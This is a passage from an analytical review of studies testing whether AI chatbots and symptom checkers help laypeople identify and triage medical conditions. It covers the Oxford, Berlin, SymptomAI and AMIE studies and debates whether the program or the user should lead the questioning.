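The most obvious objection is that the tested models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current models answer health questions significantly better than GPT-4o, and that ChatGPT no longer uses the tested model. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the gains will reach real users or only widen the gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what its users learn from it.

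Their reply is convincing about medical knowledge. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when tested alone, which left almost no room for more knowledge to help, yet people who used it did worse than people with a search engine. The reply is less convincing about the conversation itself, which developers can also improve. According to OpenAI, current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version was. This change may be major or minor, since a sixfold increase could mean going from 1% of replies to 6% or from 10% to 60%.

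Some evidence suggests that the problem has persisted. When the *CARE-Bench* team typed "I feel dizzy" into ChatGPT-5.5 on 20 May 2026, it gave a long answer and asked for more information only at the end. *CARE-Bench* argues that a dizzy person would have trouble finding that question, which was the useful part of the answer. This is a single example, and it concerns advice on what to do next more than the cause of the dizziness.

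*MedRoundsQA* (2026) describes a review of 943 simulated consultations in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat or Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the wrong diagnosis. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions the reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with heart failure becomes breathless when lying flat. In another 13%, it gave a broad diagnosis although the case supported a more specific one. All three models made nearly the same mix of errors, but the stronger models made fewer errors overall. These consultations were simulated too, so they are weak evidence of how often real users would be misled.

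Another objection, from Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, is that the participants asked about made-up illnesses, and people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. Someone who has a stiff neck can answer a question about it without searching through a page of text, and has a stronger reason to keep asking than a participant paid £2.25. But a frightened person in pain might describe the problem less clearly. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to avoid putting sick people at risk.

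This objection applies more to the percentages than to the comparison between groups, because all four groups read the same scenarios. The scenarios may still favour web search slightly, because they don't contain the answer to every follow-up question, and that matters more to someone talking to a chatbot than to someone reading the NHS website.

The habits seen in the trial also appear in real conversations. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations from large public datasets of chatbot use. Some users left out important context, and some asked leading questions that could draw the chatbot into agreeing with them. The conversations contain about 25,000 user messages, or just over two each, which leaves little chance to correct a poor start. The study did not measure whether users ended up with the right diagnosis.

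A third objection to the scoring is that people can make a sensible decision about a headache without being able to name a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and the chatbot users judged urgency about as well as the control group. Listing more conditions also improved the chance of a match, so people who copied several causes from an NHS page would have had an advantage over chatbot users who wrote down one. But a tool that suggests causes should leave people with a better idea of the cause, and asking them to name it is a reasonable way to test whether it does.

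Variation in spelling and wording is a smaller concern. A computer program matched the answers to the doctors' lists and allowed for small differences. In 200 answers that the researchers also marked by hand, it wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two, so its errors roughly cancelled out.

The control group is as outdated as the chatbots, because search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries at the time of the trial. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the chatbots of 2024 did not help British adults identify common conditions, but much weaker evidence of how large the gap is today.

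### Ada's and ChatGPT's advice in the Berlin trial

The Berlin trial avoided the first of the two losses because its participants did not have to describe any symptoms. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Germany between 14 and 16 March 2024 for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had posted online and judged whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor or only self-care. They then saw a prepared screen with advice from either Ada or ChatGPT for that case, and judged again.

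Participants in the trial didn't type anything into either tool themselves. The research team had given ChatGPT the full description of each case and asked how urgent the problem was and whether to see a doctor. For Ada, three team members had entered each case separately, and participants saw the result that the majority of the three got. The article doesn't state which version of ChatGPT the team used. The trial measured only triage, so it shows whether people made better decisions about care but not whether they had a better idea of the cause.

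| Care the case required | Before seeing Ada's advice | After | Before seeing ChatGPT's advice | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| A doctor, but not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions by 11 percentage points, while ChatGPT's made practically no difference. The ChatGPT group's results show that thinking about a case a second time doesn't improve decisions by itself. The before-and-after studies of web search could not rule out that effect.

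Most of Ada's benefit came from minor complaints. The published percentages imply that 34 more people in the Ada group were right after seeing its advice than before, and that 29 of them had read a case that needed only self-care. Most participants had first sent such patients to a doctor, and Ada's advice convinced some of them that this was unnecessary. ChatGPT had the opposite effect, with 39 of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading its advice choosing more urgent care.

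For emergencies, ChatGPT's advice seems to have been at least as useful as Ada's. But judging from the percentages, only 22 people in each group read an emergency case, so a small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that Ada prevents unnecessary visits than that Ada is safer.

Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people frequently ignored bad advice, but their figures for how often people followed good and bad advice can't be right. According to the article, 170 people in the Ada group began with a wrong answer and then received correct advice, but only 141 of the group's 301 members began with a wrong answer. For ChatGPT, the article gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, but it is 73%. These errors don't affect the main result, but they leave little support for the idea that users can filter out a tool's mistakes.

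Ada's result also may not apply to other symptom checkers. The researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests, and it had given the right advice for 19 of these 27 cases. A weaker program could make people's decisions worse. More than half of the participants had a university degree, and their average age was 31, so they don't represent the many older people who look up symptoms.

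The same team interviewed 24 people who used the tools themselves, mostly friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers. Ada shows how many people out of 100 with the same symptoms have each condition. One participant saw "4 out of 100" beside a broken ankle and decided to go with the most likely condition instead. Another complained that ChatGPT gave technical names without saying how common the diseases were.

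A third participant had been fairly sure a problem wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. The participant still thought these possibilities were unlikely, but felt confused. When people couldn't reconcile a list with what they already believed, they often decided to see a doctor quickly. A longer list scores better in most tests, but it may leave people less certain about what they have.

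### Trials with newer models and redesigned chatbots

A much larger trial has finished in China. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a registry entry from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, describes 6,360 adults who each read one of 48 short vignettes and named up to three possible causes. They then used either DeepSeek (v3 or r1) or a search engine, and answered again. The university also tested four language models alone and 33 experienced physicians on the same vignettes. The entry lists the trial dates as 27 April to 1 July 2025, but the university appears not to have published any results by early December 2026.

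This trial could settle several points that the Oxford trial left open. People answer before and after using their tool, so the trial can show whether chatbots lead them away from correct first guesses. The ranked lists will also allow standard top-1 and top-3 scores, and Syfrah, a site that lists clinical trials, gives top-1 accuracy as a planned outcome.

However, one of the study's exclusion rules could distort the comparison. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If careless participants tend to be quick, the rule removes more of them from the DeepSeek group and makes DeepSeek look better. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered "don't know", which is often the truthful answer after looking up symptoms.

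Other researchers are testing ways to reduce the losses. One is to have the model lead the interview, as Breda and Sunshine did. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial of a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to ask about the patient's history before suggesting anything. It must then list the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each, and how urgently to seek care. The questions should bring out missing symptoms, and the likelihoods should help people choose among the suggestions.

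The comparison group in Lahore will use GPT-4o without these instructions, and both groups may also search the web with AI summaries switched off. Both groups use the same model, so any difference can be attributed to the design of the conversation. The trial opened in July 2026 and should finish in July 2027, when GPT-4o will be more than three years old. With 220 participants, the trial will probably detect only a large improvement. If each person completes one scenario and a third of the comparison group are right, the redesigned chatbot would have to raise that share by about 18 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

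Capital Medical University in Beijing plans to train users in a trial called *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. Some of the 525 participants will learn to describe symptoms under six headings, in a lesson of about three minutes. They will then use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. The university planned to run the trial from 20 June to 20 July 2026, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting on 25 June. The lesson might lead to fewer incomplete first messages, but it would do less for people who receive the right suggestion and don't recognise it.

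## Whether the program or the user should lead the questioning

Some researchers think the choice between a chatbot and a symptom checker matters less than whether the tool takes a proper medical history. Even a chatbot trained on a lot of medicine can't use facts the user leaves out, and a symptom checker that asks good questions may still interpret the answers poorly. If these researchers are right, a language model that interviews people the way a symptom checker does could suggest better diagnoses than an ordinary chatbot or symptom checker.

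In user-led questioning, the user decides what to tell the tool, as when the woman with the sudden headache types whatever seems important to her. In program-led questioning, the program asks for what it needs before it answers. Some earlier findings favour program-led questioning. Symptom checkers that asked more questions were more accurate in the 2020 audit by Ceney and colleagues, and just over half of the sampled chatbot users in the Oxford trial began with an incomplete message. Breda and Sunshine also cite older estimates, the first from 1975, that 75–80% of diagnoses are based on the patient's history alone. But a tool that asks more questions may also be better in other ways, so these findings couldn't show how much the questions themselves help.

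### Google's experiment with five kinds of interview

To find out, Breda, Sunshine and their colleagues at Google ran an experiment. From June 2025 to April 2026, they invited American Fitbit users to discuss their symptoms with a program called SymptomAI in the Fitbit app. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed at least one conversation. The researchers assigned them at random to one of five versions of the program, which all ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash but had different written instructions.

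| Version | Who decides what the program asks | When the program lists causes |
|---|---|---|
| User-led | Mostly the user, as the program responds the way it normally would | At any point |
| Fixed standard questions | The researchers, who wrote the questions | At the end |
| Flexible standard questions | The researchers set the topics, and the program chooses the wording and skips what is irrelevant | At the end |
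| Free questions, running list | The program | After every answer |
| Free questions, final list | The program | At the end |

The standard questions, which medical students learn to ask, cover where the symptoms are, when they started, how severe and frequent they are, what makes them better or worse, other illnesses, risk factors such as family history, and the effect on daily life. The program could ask at most two questions at a time and had to finish within six turns. It then summarised the history and listed five possible causes. The free-question versions grew out of an earlier Google prototype, which *Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes as proactively guiding users towards the information they need.

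Even a good set of standard questions can miss something important. The fixed questions cover when a symptom started but not how quickly it reached its worst, which is the most useful clue in a sudden headache. The instructions also put the advice on urgent care after the list of causes, so a woman with a brain haemorrhage might answer several rounds of questions before she is told to get help.

### How much the guided versions gained

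A list counted as correct if one of its five causes matched the diagnosis the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The two versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the two with free questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .235). All four guided versions did significantly better than the user-led one (P values from <.001 to .022). Because the researchers assigned the versions at random and used the same model in each, this comparison is much better evidence for program-led questioning than the correlation among symptom checkers.

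The paper gives the average gain as 27.57% but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. The published percentages and P value match 162 correct lists out of 209 with standard questions and 160 out of 222 with free ones, or 74.7% overall. That would put the user-led version at about 59% correct if the gain is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

The reported P values make a user-led accuracy of 59% unlikely. If the counts above are right, at most 86 of the 517 cases that clinicians marked came from the user-led version. With 59% of those correct, a comparison with both free-question versions pooled would give a P value of about .03. Comparing each version separately should give higher P values, but the paper reports lower ones, .003 and .022. A user-led accuracy of around 50% fits these values better, so the gain was probably between 20 and 28 percentage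 points.

The questions may not account for all of that gain. The instructions for the standard-question versions also told the model it was an expert diagnostician and required five causes, each with a reason. The user-led instructions required a list of causes but did not set a number, and a shorter list has fewer chances of a match. Some user-led conversations ended without a list, although the researchers favoured those with one when choosing cases for the clinicians.

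The comparison between standard and free questions has a similar problem. The version with a running list was instructed to put specificity before prevalence and rank causes by how well they explained the symptoms. This is close to the "fit" list in Ada DX, and it could make the program miss some common diagnoses. The result is still encouraging for simple designs, since a short set of questions from a medical textbook did at least as well as questions the model chose.

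Two published transcripts help explain the gain. In one, which appears to be user-led, a participant typed only "Fatigue". The program replied with four bullet points of questions, and the participant answered "Headache". After five more bullet points, the participant added only that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily activities. The program then gave a general list of causes that included thyroid disorders. The participant's reported diagnosis was Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid gland, but the clinicians thought the conversation contained too little information to support it.

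In the other transcript, the program asked about two things at a time and the participant answered nearly all of them. The program correctly put a urinary tract infection first. But the participant's opening message had already mentioned an urgent need to urinate, pain in the lower abdomen and cloudy urine, which suggest that diagnosis without any interview. The program never asked the participant's sex, so it introduced one of its other suggestions, an ovarian cyst, with "If you are female".

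### Who reported a diagnosis

Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants, about 9%, reported a usable diagnosis, and clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases. The researchers also removed conversations with fewer than ten words from the user and those that a language model judged too poor to support any diagnosis. Random assignment made the five groups alike at the start, but the people who remained may not have been. The filter may have removed more user-led conversations than guided ones, which would make the user-led version look better than it was. But the accuracy figures also exclude people who gave up during a long interview and so got no suggestions.

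Participants reported the diagnoses themselves, so some may have misunderstood or misremembered what the doctor told them. Some had received the diagnosis before they talked to SymptomAI. A person who has lived with migraine for years knows which symptoms to mention, so the program's task is easier than with a new headache. Participants also saw the program's list before reporting a diagnosis, which might have influenced how some of them named it.

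These problems affect the percentages more than the difference between versions, because all five groups reported their diagnoses in the same way. The experiment also measured only the program's list. In the Oxford trial, users often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot made it, and a better interview may not solve that.

The researchers later gave the same transcripts to newer Gemini models, which produced only slightly better lists of diagnoses. This supports the view that missing information limits accuracy more than the model's medical knowledge does. It doesn't show how well the newer models would conduct the interview, because the questions in the transcripts had already been asked.

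Some diseases remained hard to identify. SymptomAI included the reported diagnosis in 90% of mental health cases but only 60% of the 75 hormonal, metabolic and kidney cases. Many of these diseases, such as diabetes and an underactive thyroid, need a blood test to diagnose, as myeloma did in the Beijing study.

### The comparison with clinicians

Three family doctors reviewed the 517 cases. For each case, two of them read the conversation with the program's suggestions removed and wrote their own lists of five causes, without looking anything up. The third doctor ranked these two lists and SymptomAI's without knowing who had written them, then saw the reported diagnosis and marked each list. SymptomAI's list ranked best in 53.3% of cases, compared with the 33% expected if all three lists were equally good.

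SymptomAI was also more likely than a doctor to include the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. This means that for every case only the doctor got right, there were 2.56 that only the program got right, or about 72% of the cases in which just one of them was right. Because the ratio leaves out cases that both got right or both got wrong, it doesn't mean that SymptomAI was 2.56 times as accurate.

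The doctors and the program did about equally well when the doctors felt confident in their lists. The program's advantage came when the doctors felt neutral or unsure. Breda and Sunshine take this as a sign that the program works well with limited information. But an unsure doctor would normally ask the patient another question, which these doctors couldn't do.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation but think its effect was small, because SymptomAI was also ahead in the conversations that the doctors considered complete. That reasonably answers part of the objection, but it doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that SymptomAI's "end-to-end real-world performance is superior to board certified clinicians", since no doctor in the comparison interviewed a patient. The study is good evidence that a language model can interpret a finished interview at least as well as a doctor who reads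 it.

### The survey panel and the older symptom checkers

Fitbit users aren't typical of the general population, so in January and February 2025 the researchers also collected symptoms and reported diagnoses from 1,509 recently ill American adults on a commercial survey panel. A language model marked the results somewhat more leniently than the clinicians did. The paper's main text gives a top-5 accuracy of 72.6% for the panel and 77.7% for the Fitbit group, but its tables give the reverse. The counts by type of disease add up to 72.6% for the Fitbit group, so the tables are evidently right and the panel did better.

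This is weak evidence that the interview works for the general population, because nobody on the panel talked to SymptomAI. The panel members, who had all already received their diagnosis, filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers rearranged the answers to look like a conversation. The result does suggest that the model can produce good lists of possible diagnoses for a broader group of people if they answer a full set of questions.

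Breda and Sunshine contrast their results with the 20–40% accuracy of traditional symptom checkers. This comparison is misleading because the best-known figure in that range, the 34% from the 2015 audit, is how often a tool's first suggestion was right. SymptomAI's 72.6% is how often any of its five suggestions was right. Its first suggestion was right 43.2% of the time.

| Tool and test | Correct cause first | Correct cause in first five |
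|---|---|---|
| SymptomAI, 1,228 Fitbit users, all five versions | 43% | 73% |
| Ada (2018 version), 30 emergency patients | 30% | 70% |
| WebMD (2023), the same 30 emergency patients | 40% | 60% |
| Nine symptom checkers in 2020, 50 vignettes, corrected figures | At least 46% | At least 62% |

These tests used different cases and different graders, so they can't establish a ranking, but they show that most of the apparent gap disappears when the scoring is the same. SymptomAI's figures include the user-led version, so the guided versions alone would score somewhat higher. A real comparison would randomly assign people with new symptoms to SymptomAI or a symptom checker, but the experiment did not include a symptom checker.

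All the researchers worked for Google at the time of the study, and they designed the program and chose how to test it. The paper describes SymptomAI as a research prototype with no commitment to a future product. However, Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* lists feedback from the company's Symptom Checker Labs study among the sources for that coach, so Google has a commercial interest in this kind of research. That interest doesn't obviously favor the guided versions, since the user-led version also ran on Google's model.

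### A program-led interview before a clinic visit

A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used patients' medical records to check the diagnoses. Researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested a program called AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. They released the results in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study in October (Schaekermann, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, 2026).

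Between April and November 2025, patients with a new complaint talked to AMIE by text up to five days before a prompt appointment with a doctor or nurse practitioner. AMIE first ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but replies were slow, so the team switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations. The program keeps a working list of possible causes and a note of missing information, and uses both to choose its next question, much as a symptom checker does. Before it suggests anything, it summarises the story and asks the patient to correct mistakes.

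Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the conversation and 98 also attended the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 55 cases (56%), in its first three in 73 (75%) and in its full list of up to seven in 88 (90%).

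These scores are high for real patients, but the final diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE. The doctor or nurse practitioner who saw the patient had usually received AMIE's list of possible causes before the appointment. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis was based on clinical judgment without a confirming test, and AMIE tended to be more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a test. A clinician who had read "sinusitis" on AMIE's list might have been more likely to diagnose sinusitis. AMIE could also have been more accurate in these cases because complaints that need no test are often easier to recognise.

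In a blinded comparison, other doctors found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and those of the clinicians who saw the patients. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's conversation. AMIE usually wrote longer lists, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length to keep the doctors from telling them apart.

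A doctor watched every conversation over a video link, ready to stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of harm or serious distress. No doctor had to stop one. The supervising doctor added something three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which describes the published version, reports corrections or additions to as many as six conversations.

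Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The Hits Radio headline *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* therefore overstates the evidence. The study supports AMIE's safety when a doctor is watching and the patient already has an appointment, which is very different from someone using it alone at home with a sudden headache.

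Brodeur and colleagues also examined AMIE's working lists of diagnoses during the interviews. In successful conversations, the right diagnosis often appeared after the patient's first message, and the lists improved with further questions. Further questions didn't help in unsuccessful conversations, but this is partly true by definition, since a conversation would count as successful if they had led to the right diagnosis. AMIE's confidence rose during the interview whether or not its diagnosis was right, so a long interview may make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

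The study had no group that used a user-led chatbot, so it can't show how much the interview contributed. It does show that a program-led interview is practical with real patients and can produce lists of possible diagnoses about as good as a clinician's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

### Whether consumer chatbots ask before they answer

Breda and Sunshine write that all major consumer chatbots follow the user-led approach, which they call "the current status quo" in their July 2026 summary. They did not test any consumer chatbot, so this is their description of the market rather than a finding. Their user-led version was a fast model from early 2025 with a few added instructions, which may behave differently from a chatbot in late 2026.

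Chatbots ask some questions, and OpenAI says they do so more often than they used to, but they don't always wait for the answers before giving advice. In the *CARE-Bench* team's dizziness example, ChatGPT-5.5 gave its advice first, and a user who has just received an answer has little reason to continue. The participant with fatigue answered very few of the program's questions and still got a list of causes.

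Users can also ask a chatbot to interview them. SymptomAI's guided versions use ordinary text instructions to a general model, so anyone could tell a chatbot to ask two questions at a time and to list causes only after it has finished asking. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman argues for teaching the public how to use commercial AI tools for their health. This could help people who use chatbots often, and the planned trial in Beijing would test a three-minute lesson.

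Changing the chatbot looks more promising than teaching its users. A developer can change the default for every user at once, including those too ill or frightened to remember a lesson. A lesson also can't cover the details that matter for each symptom. Someone with a headache may know to describe it fully and still not realise that how quickly it began matters more than how severe it is.

Developers have reasons to hesitate, though. Many health questions don't need an interview, and someone who wants to know what a thunderclap headache is would find one annoying. A chatbot would have to recognise when a person is describing their own symptoms, and interrupt the interview when an answer suggests an emergency. SymptomAI's fixed instructions don't clearly provide for such interruptions.

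### A language model for the conversation and a separate engine for the diagnosis

In a combined design, a language model handles the conversation and a different program works out the causes. Ada's American website already works partly this way. The user can write "it hit me like a hammer when I picked up my case" without searching a menu for the right term, and the diagnosis is still as consistent as a probabilistic network's.

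The weak point is the language model's translation of the user's message into symptoms for the network. If the model records the woman's message as "severe headache" and drops the sudden start, the network will rank migraine far above a haemorrhage. Ada lets users correct the list of symptoms, but a user who doesn't know that the sudden start matters may not notice that it's missing.

Some indirect evidence supports separating the steps. The models that Singh and colleagues tested did better when they first rewrote a patient's story as a clinical vignette. But the same model did both steps, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate diagnostic engine is better. Exomiser does better than language models when given lists of medical terms, which suggests that a specialised engine can be better once the findings are in the right form, at least for genetic diseases.

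Google's researchers have also tried separating the interview from the advice. In an earlier simulation that Brodeur and colleagues describe, AMIE took the history without telling the patient about possible causes, then passed its list of causes and a plan to a supervising doctor. It did better at this than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors. This arrangement protects patients from a wrong list, but every conversation needs a doctor, and someone looking up a symptom at home usually doesn't have one.

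The improvement Ada reports is for its combined system as a whole. To find out whether the separate engine is worth having, researchers would need to give the same interview answers to Ada's network and to a language model alone. Some of those answers could come from SymptomAI's transcripts, which Google is making available to qualified researchers.
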